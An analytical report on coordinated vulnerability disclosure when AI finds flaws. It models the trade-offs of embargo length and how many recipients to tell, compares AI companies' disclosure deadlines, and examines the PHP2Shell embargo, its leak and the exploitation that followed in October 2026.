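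| Embargo and rediscovery rate | 10 recipients | 100 recipients |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days, r = 0.00016 | 94% | 55% |
| 30 days, r = 0.005 | 81% | 47% |
| 90 days, r = 0.00016 | 82% | 16% |
| 90 days, r = 0.005 | 53% | 11% |

With 10 recipients, a 30-day embargo at the higher rediscovery rate is about as safe as a 90-day embargo at the lower one. If AI has raised rediscovery that much, cutting the embargo to a third of its length only restores the old level of secrecy. With 100 recipients, rediscovery hardly matters because most of the risk comes from leaks. The risks of leaks and rediscovery are equal when there are r/e recipients, which is 25 here.

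In the water utility's case, the maintainers took 33 days to write a patch, and 20 distributions then knew of the flaw for seven days. Under the same assumptions, the chance of rediscovery over the 40 days is about 18 percent and the chance of a leak from the mailing list is about 3 percent, so a faster patch would do far more to keep this flaw secret than a shorter list.

The leak rate is the least certain input. Leakers seldom admit to it, and when a secret gets out it can be hard to tell a leak from a rediscovery. If e were ten times higher, 10 recipients would be as dangerous as 100 are in the table. AI may also have created a new way for secrets to leak. Stanley, in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, tells his colleagues to be careful with public AI services when they write advisories or fixes under embargo. Anything they type there goes outside the group that agreed to keep the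 secret.

### When one more recipient is worth telling

Telling another recipient is worth the risk if the harm it can prevent outweighs the expected harm from it leaking the flaw. Let B be the harm that would follow publication if nobody were protected, and C the share of that harm that existing recipients can prevent. The harm after an orderly publication is then B(1 − C). Let A be the harm if the flaw leaks before the patch. A is normally larger than B, because attackers can strike while no fix exists.

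If S is the probability that the secret survives, the expected harm is:

S × B(1 − C) + (1 − S) × A

Now add a recipient that could prevent a further share c of the harm by publication day. Whenever the secret survives, this saves cB. But the new recipient might leak, with a probability of roughly eT over the embargo, and a leak turns a harm of B(1 − C) into a harm of A. Both effects matter only in cases where the secret would otherwise have survived, so S cancels. To first order, meaning that the tiny product of eT and c is ignored, the recipient is worth telling if:

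cB > eT(A − B(1 − C))

With A = 3, B = 1, C = 0.5 and the same e as before, the threshold for telling a recipient 30 days ahead is 1.5 percent of total harm. It falls to 0.35 percent at seven days and 0.05 percent at one day. A cloud company that could protect a tenth of everything at risk easily qualifies for 30 days' notice. A water utility that accounts for a thousandth of the harm qualifies for one day's notice, but not for seven or 30.

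This favours telling recipients in stages. If 10 recipients know about a flaw for the full 30 days and another 90 learn of it on the last day, the chance that it stays secret is about 80 percent, almost the same as if the 90 had never been told. If the 90 have a week instead of a day, the chance falls to 71 percent, and if all 100 know from the start, it falls to 47 percent.

But short notice helps only a recipient that can act on it, so c depends on T. A bank with staff on call can do a lot in a day. The water utility needed 25 days to install its update, though it might have restricted remote logins in one day.

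The model leaves out several things that could change the answer:

- **Leaks are correlated.** Twenty distributions on one mailing list share a server, and a single break-in would expose the secret to the intruder whatever each member did. A twenty-first member then adds little risk, while opening the list at all adds a good deal. It makes more sense to weigh whole channels than single recipients.
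- **Early patching leaves clues.** A recipient that fixes its own public servers before the release may show attackers where to look without telling anyone anything. The more useful its advance notice is, the more it may give away.
- **Harm differs between systems.** The share c refers to harm, so ten machines in a hospital could count for more than a thousand in shops. Nobody has good figures for this, and a rule that counts machines instead would favour large technology companies.

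The value of r is probably not constant either, since most rediscovery in the 2017 data happened in the first month, and a new model could cause a burst of it at any time. The formula also leaves out the benefit to recipients that have already protected themselves, which are safer even after a leak.

### How a deadline changes behaviour

Rediscovery strongly affects how long an embargo should last, although it drops out of the rule for adding a recipient. In the same model, another day of embargo is worthwhile only if it lets people prevent an additional share of the total harm greater than (r + ne)(A − B(1 − C))/B. With the illustrative figures, this threshold is 1.75 percent a day for 10 recipients and 6.25 percent for 100. An embargo should therefore end when the daily gain from preparation falls below the threshold, even if some recipients are not ready.

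That calculation treats the speed of preparation as fixed, but economists have concentrated on how the deadline affects it. In the standard model, by Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu, a coordinator chooses how long to keep a flaw secret, and the software company then chooses when to release a patch. The company bears only part of its users' losses, so without a deadline it patches too late. Because the company needs both enough time to do the work and a reason to start, the best deadline is neither zero nor infinite, as *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result.

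Fix times at the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' findings to software companies, look consistent with this. The programme gives companies 120 days to fix a flaw. Lbath and colleagues found that the median fix took between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Companies seem to use most of the time they get, though the programme may also attract flaws that need three months to fix. The median for the most recent quarter was 148 days, based on only 28 cases.

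Later models gave users and attackers more active roles. Landolt and colleagues describe one by Choi and others, in which an update protects only the users who install it, while publication helps attackers work out the flaw. In another, by Canann, disclosure improves matters only if attackers can find unknown flaws so easily that they would attack even without disclosure, and if enough users still patch. AI makes the first condition more likely, but the second is doubtful for infrastructure, where many users patch late or never.

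Landolt and colleagues argue that coordinated disclosure has depended on three things: attackers do not yet know the flaw, the patch arrives before anyone else rediscovers it, and turning the patch into an exploit takes longer than installing it. They think AI is undermining all three. Laboratory evidence supports them on exploits, and maintainers' accounts support them on rediscovery. Records of real attacks do not yet show faster exploitation. Lbath and colleagues report that, for flaws that reach the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities within 90 days of their CVE record, the median delay has been two to five days in every year since 2022.

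### The deadlines finders set

Anthropic has made the largest change. For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* gives maintainers 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 for the rest, instead of 90 for all. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the target is seven days, with a possible seven more. A maintainer who has not answered after 15 days can expect Anthropic to bring in an outside coordinator. After a patch, Anthropic will usually wait 30 days before publishing full technical details, down from 45, and may wait longer if the patch is unusually complex to install.

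The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *AI找漏洞太快* (2026), reports that Anthropic says the 90-day window was based on the assumption that a flaw could stay private for a long time and that other researchers were unlikely to find it. Anthropic also accepts that flaws in critical infrastructure or technical standards may take longer than 30 or 45 days to fix, and says it will negotiate a reasonable schedule with the suppliers.

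OpenAI sets no fixed deadline for disclosing a flaw, with or without the maintainer's consent. In *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), the company said it expected its models to find more flaws, and increasingly complex ones, which could take closer collaboration and more time to fix. It normally publishes only with the maintainer's consent. Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), it may publish without consent if there is credible evidence of active exploitation, the maintainer is unreachable or careless, or the public interest requires it. It may also tell a national response team or another government body instead of the public.

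Google Project Zero still gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw and waits 30 more before publishing details, but it allows only seven days for flaws under active attack. Tech Brew's *Anthropic loosens the lid on Mythos* describes a 2015 dispute in which Google published a flaw before Microsoft could patch it, and Microsoft accused Google of wanting a "gotcha" moment.

All three companies treat active exploitation as a reason to publish, because by then secrecy mainly keeps defenders from learning about the flaw. The kernel team goes further and immediately releases fixes for publicly known bugs, and its rules count every bug found with AI as publicly known. For other bugs, it will hold a finished fix for up to seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases. That limit starts only once a fix exists, so it does not restrict how long the flaw stays secret before then.

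A published deadline also works only if the finder keeps to it. In an early check of Anthropic's dashboard, the security firm VulnCheck found 10 findings that had passed the 90-day limit and that Anthropic had not revealed. Anthropic has since given maintainers 30 extra days to fix overdue high- and critical-severity flaws, and says that from 1 January 2027 it will publish those that remain unfixed.

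### Shorter or longer

Those who want shorter embargoes argue that an embargo on an AI-found flaw protects a secret that others already have. Peisach (2026), in *Documentation*, quotes a message in which Linus Torvalds, who leads kernel development, proposed treating any security bug found by AI as public. One reply is that public AI services are slow and expensive, so saying that anyone could find the flaw with the same model amounts to saying that anyone could find any flaw with enough time and money. Stanley records this point but still advises avoiding embargoes unless they are necessary. The reply was stronger in May 2026 than it is now, given how quickly the cost of capable models has fallen.

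A better reply is that counting honest duplicates overstates the danger. When two researchers report the same flaw to the same maintainer, only one more person knows about it, and that person is keeping it secret. The Next Web reports that VulnCheck logged 495 exploited flaws in the first half of 2026 and judged AI-assisted discovery "overhyped relative to the evidence available today". This suggests that r is well below the rate at which maintainers see duplicates. But it is weak evidence about next year, and a finder who waits for attackers to catch up before shortening the deadline will act too late.

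Another argument for setting a deadline is that maintainers work faster when one is approaching. This is convincing for large companies, but much less so for two volunteers with a hundred reports to handle. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in open-source projects and knew of patches for 629. Many of those reports were recent, but how a report reaches the maintainer seems to matter too. Lbath and colleagues calculate that maintainers had fixed 25 percent of the flaws reported after review by an outside firm and 5 percent of those Anthropic reported directly. The reviewed flaws may also have been more serious, so review alone may not explain the gap.

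If the deadline passes without a patch, publication leaves users nearly as exposed as a leak would. The harm is then closer to A than to B, although a public warning lets operators restrict access or watch for attacks. Setting a 30-day deadline is therefore a bet that it will lead to many more flaws being patched than being published without a patch. Anthropic tries to make patches more likely by including a proposed fix where it can and by agreeing with each project on a pace the project can sustain.

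Dropping embargoes altogether creates a problem for distributors, who repackage the software. Willy Tarreau, who had predicted the end of embargoes, now removes unneeded details from his description of a fix, then merges and releases it. Yves-Alexis Perez objected that this also hides security fixes from distributors, who "definitely miss things" without a warning. Attackers can have a model look for such fixes, but a small distribution may not have the staff or budget to do the same.

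The argument for longer embargoes is that repairs can be slow. OpenAI's argument that complex flaws need time is reasonable when dozens of suppliers implement the same flawed protocol. But OpenAI made it in June 2025, when few others could run comparable searches, and an open-ended promise of secrecy removes the pressure to fix flaws that the economic models rely on. Chrome's record shows that a well-staffed team doesn't need 90 days. In 2026 the Chrome team fixed flaws reported by outsiders in a median of 36 to 45 days, and when the report credited an AI system, the median was 16 to 26 days.

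Bagnall gives a better reason for some secrecy. AI makes it easier to build an exploit from a patch or an announcement, so it matters more that everyone patches at the same time, which takes coordination beforehand. This supports holding a finished fix for a few days while distributors prepare, but not a long embargo in general, because extra time helps only those who know about the flaw. If the researcher in the example had delayed publication from day 40 to day 90, the water utility would have unknowingly run a vulnerable appliance for fifty more days and been no better prepared on day 90.

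## The PHP flaws of October 2026

An embargo in 2026 tested most of these arguments. In August, researchers working with AI showed that attackers could take over web servers through two flaws in PHP, now known as PHP2Shell. Nearly 100 companies eventually learned of the flaws under the embargo. Details leaked two days before the planned release, and one recipient published patched software hours before everyone else.

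The flaws were in the PHP runtime, the program that executes PHP code. Kubisz (2026) explains in *PHP2Shell and Docker* that updating an application therefore could not fix them, and that its login page gave no protection. The security company Wiz exploited the standard ready-to-run packages of WordPress, Drupal and Joomla, and warned that even a "Hello World" script could be vulnerable. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) lists every version from 5.4.0 to 8.5.11 as affected.

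The memory flaw, CVE-2026-109618, occurs when a request reaches PHP's memory limit at a particular moment. PHP can then leave internal data half-built and later treat it as valid. On the Apache web server with PHP loaded as a module, an attacker can trigger this before the site's own code runs, and researchers took over such servers in their default settings. On PHP-FPM, another common set-up, they had to go through the site's code. The stale-state flaw, CVE-2026-109619, occurs when a fatal error leaves PHP pointing at memory that belonged to an earlier request. Its reporter used it to run code through one real application.

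### A known weakness without a known attack

PHP's developers had seen signs of the memory flaw two years earlier. In 2024 the security company Quarkslab carried out the first outside audit of PHP in years. A developer working for the PHP Foundation noticed the problem while fixing one of Quarkslab's findings. The foundation is a non-profit that pays several of PHP's core developers. According to the foundation, the security team could imagine an attack but found no concrete way to carry one out, and turned to flaws with a clear impact.

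The team drafted several fixes, but each risked breaking existing programs, giving attackers a new way to crash servers, or forcing changes on many third-party extensions. The team made decisions by consensus, and its members could not agree. The few people who knew that part of the code well had other duties, so work stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation calls the delay a "structural failure", and the team is moving towards majority decisions. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Foundation also wants companies that depend on PHP to pay for its security work.

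No outside finder had reported the flaw in 2024, so nobody had set a deadline. With little time available, it also made sense to put flaws with a proven attack first, as long as working out an attack took rare expertise. Other projects have presumably set aside similar weaknesses because nobody could show how to exploit them. A capable model can change that assessment by working out an attack on a flaw the project already knows about.

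### From the audit to a hundred vendors

The Foundation scanned PHP with Claude Mythos earlier in 2026, but credits later reports with revealing the full impact of the memory flaw. On 30 July, the security firm Calif began an audit under Patch the Planet, a programme through which OpenAI gives open-source projects access to its restricted cyber models. Twelve days later, on 11 August, Calif reported a way to run code on a server without logging in, which had the same root cause as the 2024 problem. *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026) reports that Calif had asked Dusch, a security engineer at the Foundation, for an urgent meeting and had a small exploit running. OpenAI reported the same cause, also on 11 August. Wiz followed on 24 August, and OpenAI reported further ways to attack on 18 September.

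From 11 August, the Foundation prioritized the fix over its other security work. The faulty pattern could occur in many places in PHP's code, and missing one would have required another emergency release. Three developers did most of the repair, while Dusch handled communication.

The list of people to tell grew because the patch had to reach users through Debian, Ubuntu, Red Hat, the official images on Docker Hub (a public library of ready-to-run software) and the many images built on those. The maintainers also worked with suppliers of web application firewalls, which filter hostile requests before they reach a site. OpenAI and Wiz contacted large cloud hosts that the PHP team had no direct contact with.

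Nils Adermann, a Foundation board member, put the total at close to 100 vendors. At the leak rate assumed in the earlier model, one in 5,000 per recipient per day, a group that size has about a 2 percent chance of a leak each day, or 13 percent over a week. We can't tell from one leak whether that rate is realistic, but if it is, a leak was not very unlikely.

### The secret comes out in pieces

The planned release date was 22 October. The final days are unusually well documented because several companies run honeypots, decoy servers that record attacks. *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says* (Riley, 2026) covers Amazon's decoys, and *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (GreyNoise, 2026) gives GreyNoise's own sensor records and the dates of the CVE entries. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) gives the times for Chainguard, which supplies hardened builds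 of open-source software.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 12 October, 21:03 | PHP's team reserves the two CVE identifiers | GreyNoise |
| 16 October | A researcher tells Chainguard that something is coming in PHP, and Chainguard finds the flaw that night | Barnes |
| 17 October | Chainguard receives the full details | Barnes |
| 17 October | Amazon's decoys record the earliest known attempt | Riley |
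| 20 October, about 15:00 | The CVE identifiers begin to circulate online | The PHP Foundation |
| 20 October, 21:57 | OffSeq's decoys receive a request shaped like an exploit | OffSeq |
| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard publishes patched builds | Barnes |
| 21 October, 13:48 | The first CVE record becomes public | GreyNoise |
| 21 October, about 14:00 | PHP's maintainers release the patches | Barnes |

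Chainguard's discovery may matter most for future embargoes. Dan Lorenc, its chief executive, says the tip was only that something was coming in PHP. Chainguard then used its own tools and a frontier AI model, with a basic prompt to find bad flaws in PHP, and found the same flaw by the end of the night. If that is accurate, the name of the affected software was nearly enough to reveal the flaw. In the earlier model, a secret is either safe or lost, but a hint can also speed up rediscovery by showing people with good AI models where to look.

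There are reasons to be cautious about this account. Lorenc gave it while defending his company's conduct, and Chainguard confirmed only that some of its findings matched the original report. Also, no one knows how many others searched PHP after a similar hint and found nothing.

Amazon does not know how the person behind the 17 October attempt learned of the flaw. The traffic came through a commercial anonymisation network. The person could have learned of the flaw through a leak or found it independently.

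A user started the public leak with a post on the Hacker News forum. *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the user gave the identifiers, called both flaws maximum-severity and said they affected versions back to PHP 5. The user later claimed not to have known of any restriction, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. The user gave 22 October as the release date, which was probably right at the time. The maintainers responded by bringing the release forward a day, and said they could not release immediately because distributors were still packaging the fix.

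Calif then accidentally published a video that showed the exploit working against several targets and revealed more details. Copies kept circulating after Calif deleted it. Greig reports that the Foundation believes the video sped up other people's work on exploits.

By the morning of 21 October, the EU's computer emergency team, CERT-EU, and Britain's NCSC had told organisations to prepare to immediately install a patch that was not yet public. CERT-EU added that anyone who could not do so should consider disconnecting internet-facing applications from public networks. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline that day. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that Japanese banks also went offline.

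These warnings gave everyone a few hours' notice, without the technical details. CERT/CC's objection to warnings without a remedy was weaker here, because attackers could already read the leak. An operator like the water utility could at least have found out which of its machines ran PHP and restricted access to them. It would have had to weigh that against the disruption of shutting down services over a flaw that nobody was yet known to have used successfully.

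### Chainguard's decision to publish

Lorenc gives three reasons for releasing the patched builds early: Chainguard had found the flaw and built an exploit with little effort, much was already public, and there was evidence of active exploitation. He says other security companies that knew the confidential details had confirmed exploits in the wild by Tuesday night, 20 October. He decided after a video call with several researchers and says he notified the group immediately. He believes the guidelines for coordinated disclosure permit early release once exploitation has begun. Chainguard made the builds available to everyone, not only its customers.

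Adermann, who wrote the Foundation's statement, calls the claim about confirmed exploits false. He says that vendors had reported only people "probing, trying to exploit", and that nobody had reported a successful exploit even by the official release. He also says that the participants had reviewed the embargo repeatedly as news came in, and that Chainguard acted "unilaterally without any communication with the PHP team". The Foundation objects that attackers could study the fix inside Chainguard's builds for more than six hours while most PHP users had no patch to install.

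Part of this disagreement is about the phrase "exploits in the wild", which can mean that someone is sending exploit code to real servers or that the code works. On the first meaning, Lorenc has support. *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) reports that several security companies besides Amazon and OffSeq saw attempts before the patches came out. On the second, the evidence favours Adermann, since no public record shows that any of those attempts would have succeeded, and Amazon does not know whether the early ones would have worked.

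Lorenc's and Adermann's accounts of who knew about Chainguard's decision still conflict. Both could be partly right if Lorenc decided without consulting the PHP team and then told a group of vendors. But Adermann describes what vendors had reported on the Slack channel, so the Foundation apparently knew something about the group's discussions. Barnes notes that neither man says exactly who received the notice or when.

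Barnes sides with the Foundation. He argues that if probing could end an embargo, no embargo would survive, because someone is always probing. That is true of general scanning, but requests tailored to a secret flaw suggest that outsiders already know about it, and they were a good reason to reconsider the release time. The maintainers had reserved the right to release early if details became public or evidence of active exploitation appeared, so both sides agreed that such evidence could justify an early release. They disagreed about whether the evidence was strong enough and whether one recipient could make that judgement for the rest.

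Chainguard's position is weak on that last point. Its builds protected the people who used them, but every other distributor had to keep waiting while attackers could examine the fix. If the flaw was as easy to find and exploit as Lorenc says, that also counts against publishing a fix that most people could not install. The maintainers kept to 14:00 even after the builds appeared, which left attackers with the fix and most users without it for the rest of the morning. It is unclear whether distributors could have been ready sooner.

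GreyNoise recorded its first related activity at 08:36 that morning, 55 minutes after Chainguard's release. The timing is weak evidence that the release alerted attackers, because the activity was scanning by a tool openly named "php2shell-scan", and other companies' decoys had recorded attempts earlier. No public evidence links any break-in to those six hours or shows that the early builds prevented one.

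Other recipients waited for the official release. Broadcom (2026), which also sells hardened builds, says it held its images until then and published them within an hour. It has a commercial interest in criticising a competitor, but its timing shows that a prepared supplier could keep the embargo and still deliver quickly.

### Attempts, working exploits and break-ins

Attempts to exploit the flaws rose sharply once the patches were out. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for a large part of the web, saw thousands in the ten hours before the announcement and tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it. The count reached hundreds of thousands within two hours and millions by late that evening. Amazon saw attackers use new proof-of-concept exploits against its decoys almost as soon as the exploits appeared.

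These figures count attempted attacks, and a few machines can make many of them. OffSeq logged only nine source addresses in its first 48 hours, and one of them sent 269 requests. By 28 October, GreyNoise had counted 209,276 attempts from 414 addresses.

Working exploits were much rarer in public. Calif, Wiz and OpenAI had shown that exploitation was possible, but the PHP team found no functional exploit among those circulating on 20 October. Dusch checked several that people were showing off on social media and found they worked only against specially modified containers. On 22 October, Germany's cyber security agency, the BSI, called the flaws more complicated to exploit than expected. Most attackers would have to adapt an exploit to each kind of target, according to experts cited in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026).

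GreyNoise first saw an attacker succeed at 05:14 UTC on 28 October, nearly a week after the release. The target was one of its own decoys, which ran a vulnerable copy of PHP. The attacker made the web server run operating-system commands, so the exploit worked, but no real organisation was the victim. GreyNoise's count had risen from two to six by 29 October.

Evidence of real break-ins also took time to appear. On 22 October, the company behind Wordfence, a firewall for WordPress sites, said it had blocked more than 74,000 exploit and probing attempts and had seen no confirmed compromise among the more than five million sites it protects. German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of no successful attack either. Four days later, CISA added both flaws to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities and gave US federal agencies until 29 October to patch. *PHP2Shell flaws exploited* (Constantin,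 2026) reports that Marcus Hutchins of the security firm Expel called the listing by far the best confirmation yet.

The most detailed report of a break-in comes from the security company Dream, which recovered an attacker's tools and logs. Dream says that a suspected Chinese group narrowed a list of about 19,000 internet-facing firewalls to 240 by country and software version, then compromised 24 of them, mostly on 23 and 24 October. The PHP exploit alone gave the attackers only limited control, so they combined it with an exploit for a Linux flaw that *China-Linked Hackers Exploit PHP2Shell to Root Firewalls* (Arghire, 2026) calls Fragnesia. On 22 of the firewalls they only planted webshells, hidden pages that let them return later. The other two appeared to belong to an organisation affiliated with the US government, and on those the attackers went on to collect credentials, private keys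 and information about the internal network.

Dream's logs show that the attackers took control of the firewalls, but the company could not establish how far they got beyond them. CISA declined to comment on the report. Greig reports 24 compromised firewalls, while The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) reports 25 servers and describes the exploit chain as AI-assisted. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) describes a separate attack that showed signs of AI agents at work and exposed password hashes and the secrets used to generate one-time login codes at a European government body.

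The case also shows how much the time to exploit depends on what counts as use. It is minus four days measured to Amazon's first recorded attempt, about two days to Dream's first dated compromises, and seven days to GreyNoise's first confirmed success. AI probably helped some attackers, but despite the laboratory results, it did not give everyone a reliable exploit within hours of the patch. The attackers Dream describes had a private exploit, built for one make of firewall, days before GreyNoise saw anything work on its decoys, and decoys that imitate ordinary web servers would have missed their attacks.

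*5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) reports that the mass exploitation many had feared did not appear to have happened by 27 October. This is only partly reassuring, because attackers may wait months to use a webshell they planted in October.

The repair was not quite complete either. On 23 October, PHP's maintainers advised users to turn off upload progress tracking until the next regular release because of a related but less serious problem. A month later, a flaw called phpAfterShell reopened PHP2Shell's path of attack. *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reports that if PHP is interrupted while overwriting a user's stored session, an attacker who controls the new data may be able to run code. A widely publicized patch draws researchers and attackers to the surrounding code, so the end of an embargo may lead to the discovery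 of more flaws.

### What ten weeks of secrecy bought

The embargo gave the maintainers time to write and test a difficult fix, and gave others time to prepare. On the day of the release, patches were ready for all four supported versions of PHP, and the team had helped arrange backports (patches adapted for older versions) for 7.4, 8.0 and 8.1. Firewall suppliers could prepare rules to protect sites whose owners had not yet patched. According to *Critical PHP security patches* (2026), by the hosting company Upsun, the company began to redeploy its customers' applications automatically, starting with PHP 8.2 and later, and relied on filtering at the edge of its network to protect older versions in the meantime.

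This preparation helped least where PHP was old or hidden inside another product. An analysis by VirusTotal, which collects security data, found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. About 758,000, or 15 percent, used versions that no longer receive updates. The backports stopped at version 7.4, although the flaws went back to 5.4. Only 85,000 addresses had the newest releases available before the emergency patches, but this figure somewhat exaggerates the neglect because Linux distributions often add security fixes without changing the version number. Each container image carries its own copy of PHP, so its publisher has to rebuild it before users can get the fix. Kubisz found that some publishers did this within hours while others took days, and that routine rebuilds would not fix a handful of popular images.

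The firewalls in Dream's report fall into this group. Dream has not named their maker, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was among the 100 vendors with advance notice, or whether a patch for the firewalls existed when the attackers arrived. Those two facts would be better evidence of the value of early notice for infrastructure than all the counts of blocked requests.

Nobody knows what would have happened if Calif had published on 11 August. Operators would have had no patch, probably for weeks, though some could have changed settings or filtered requests. Attackers would have had the same time to develop exploits against millions of servers. The flaws were hard to exploit, so the damage might have been less catastrophic than people feared in October, but the private exploit for the firewalls suggests that capable groups would have built working exploits in that time.

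A shorter embargo is a more realistic alternative. Under the terms that Anthropic will apply to its own reports from January 2027, the maintainers would have had until 10 September, or 24 September with an extension. They might have worked faster, chosen a cruder fix or missed the deadline. Under Project Zero's 90 days, they would have had until 9 November. The leak does not show which deadline is better. All the known leaks and early attempts to exploit the flaw came in the last week of the embargo, when many companies knew, after two months with none known. This fits the case for telling recipients in stages, but whoever made the attempt on 17 October may have been outside the group and found the flaw independently.

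## Who should be told first

The PHP team and its partners shared their secret with nearly 100 companies. Each could presumably give a good reason for knowing it, but a hospital or a power company could have given one too. The usual reasons come down to five criteria, which often conflict: whether a recipient can fix the flaw, how many people it protects, how bad the harm would be if it failed, how long it needs to prepare, and whether it can keep a secret.

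### Five criteria and four candidates

Suppose a flaw in a popular web component lets attackers run commands on a server. The maintainers have a tested patch and plan to release it in ten days. Four organisations would like to know now: a cloud host that runs 200,000 websites, a security vendor whose firewalls filter traffic for 20,000 organisations, a grid operator that supplies 1.5 million homes, and a regional hospital. The grid operator uses the component in a gateway between its offices and its control room, and the hospital uses it in its patient portal and X-ray archive.

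Only the maintainers can correct the original code. Of the four, the cloud host comes closest to fixing the flaw, because it can build the patched version and install it on its own machines. The security vendor can block the attack but can't remove the flaw. The grid operator can close its gateway for a while. The hospital has to wait for the makers of its portal and archive to fix them, though it could take the portal offline.

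The useful figure for deciding whom to tell first is how many people would go unprotected without the warning. By total number of people protected, the security vendor comes first, then the host, the grid operator and the hospital, but the people they protect overlap. If the hospital is one of the vendor's customers, the vendor's firewall may already protect it, and telling the hospital as well adds less protection than its number of patients suggests.

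Ranking by severity would reverse most of that order. A blackout or a hospital without its records can kill people, while most of the 200,000 websites could go down for a day without hurting anyone. But severity is the factor maintainers know least about. The patient portal may have no connection to the hospital's clinical systems, and an ambulance service may use one of the 200,000 websites to assign its crews.

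The grid operator also needs the most time. Suppose it can update the gateway only during maintenance two months away, while the hospital needs three weeks, the vendor three days and the host two. Advance notice can't give the grid operator or the hospital enough time, because nobody can install a patch before it exists and maintainers rarely hold a finished one for more than a week or two. So in practice, ranking organisations by the time they need only separates those that need one day from those that need ten days. It also gives slow organisations less reason to get faster, because they hear earlier by being slow. It would be fairer to ask how long a well-run organisation of the same kind would need.

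Even a well-meaning recipient may be unable to keep a flaw secret. The host can restrict the news to a few engineers, and so can the grid operator, which probably has staff who already handle confidential warnings. The security vendor may be just as discreet, but it protects its customers by sending them a rule that describes the attack to block, which partly reveals the flaw. The hospital would have to involve two suppliers and perhaps an outside IT contractor.

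The table ranks the four on each criterion, with 1 for the best claim to early notice.

| Criterion | Cloud host | Security vendor | Grid operator | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power to fix | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| People protected | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Severity of harm | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Time needed | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Secrecy | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

It makes more sense to multiply power, people and severity than to add up the ranks, because an organisation that can't act on the news gains nothing from it, however severe the harm. The product is the harm a recipient can prevent. The sum of the ranks, which puts the grid operator narrowly ahead with 10 points to the host's 11, is therefore misleading. The harm prevented has to be weighed against the risk, which grows with the length of notice and the recipient's tendency to leak, as in the earlier threshold calculation.

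On that basis, the host and the vendor should hear several days ahead. The grid operator has a good claim to a day or two of notice, which is enough time to arrange to close the gateway. Its claim to more is weak because it could not install anything in the extra days. The hospital gains most if the makers of its portal and archive hear early.

### OpenAI's five stages

OpenAI published a procedure for making such choices on 21 October 2026, the day of the PHP release. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes the company as having led the coalition that dealt with the PHP flaws, while PHP's maintainers led the fixes and the release. The procedure is for flaws that affect many products at once. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, sets out its five stages:

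1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw, assess its impact, and build and test a fix. They also have frontier AI models look for ways around the patch and for related flaws.
2. Affected organisations that need to prepare get a head start. A distributor might adapt the patch to an older release, a hosting company might test a mitigation, and a security vendor might write firewall rules.
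3. Responders bring in governments. In the PHP case, they brought in CISA, two White House bodies (the Super Intelligence Force and the Office of the National Cyber Director) and partners in other countries.
4. Once the fix and the publication plan are firm, maintainers tell more distributors, service providers and operators.
5. After the release, responders publish guidance and keep helping while operators install the patch.

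OpenAI would decide which organisations get early access based on their protective role, the time they need to respond, and their ability to keep sensitive information safe. Comparable organisations would be judged by the same criteria, and maintainers would make the final decision. The people running the process would reconsider the timetable if attackers began using the flaw, if it leaked, if a public patch revealed it, or if stalled repairs increased the danger to users.

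"Protective role" roughly combines the power to fix a flaw with the number of people protected. There is no separate test for severity of harm. A hospital arguably has a protective role towards its patients, but the examples in the second stage are all companies that protect other organisations' computers, and operators as a group are included only in the fourth. As Zorz describes them, the tests have no order of priority, so two reasonable maintainers could reach opposite decisions about the grid operator, which does well on time and secrecy but poorly on protective role.

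The promise to treat comparable organisations alike is probably the most useful part, because a company left out can point to a competitor that was included. But keeping the promise requires knowing which organisations are comparable. The PHP team needed help from OpenAI and Wiz to reach some large cloud hosts. A smaller host that none of the three knew could have passed every test and still not been told.

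The PHP case is also mixed evidence for a process that grew out of it. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, calls the collaboration a model in some ways but says it broke down "at the moment of truth". The collaboration took ten weeks of intensive work on one piece of software. OpenAI expects similar findings to increase sharply within months, and if several such cases ran at once, nobody would have time to assemble a new group for each. Maintainers would have to use a standing list of recipients. That would be quicker and more consistent, but everyone on the list would regularly learn secrets, which would make each member a better target for spies.

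OpenAI has asked maintainers, researchers and operators how long the period of secrecy should last, how to balance wide early notice against the risk of leaks, and how to repair old versions that no longer get security updates. It has also asked whether governments or operators should use a flaw to patch systems that they own or have the right to manage but can no longer log in to. In the long run, OpenAI imagines constant scanning of the whole internet that either alerts the owners of vulnerable sites or patches the sites directly.

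That last idea would help organisations that never read warnings, which no system of advance notice can do. But a scanner that can patch strangers' websites could also break into them, and an automatic update that breaks a hospital's X-ray archive is a bigger problem than one that breaks a shop's website.

### Maintainers and distributors before operators

OpenAI's stages keep the customary order, in which maintainers and large distributors hear about a flaw before operators do. The argument for this order is that maintainers can fix the flaw for everyone, while operators without a patch can usually only watch for attacks, restrict access or switch something off. Once a patch exists, one distributor's package reaches every operator that uses it, including those who don't know they run the affected code.

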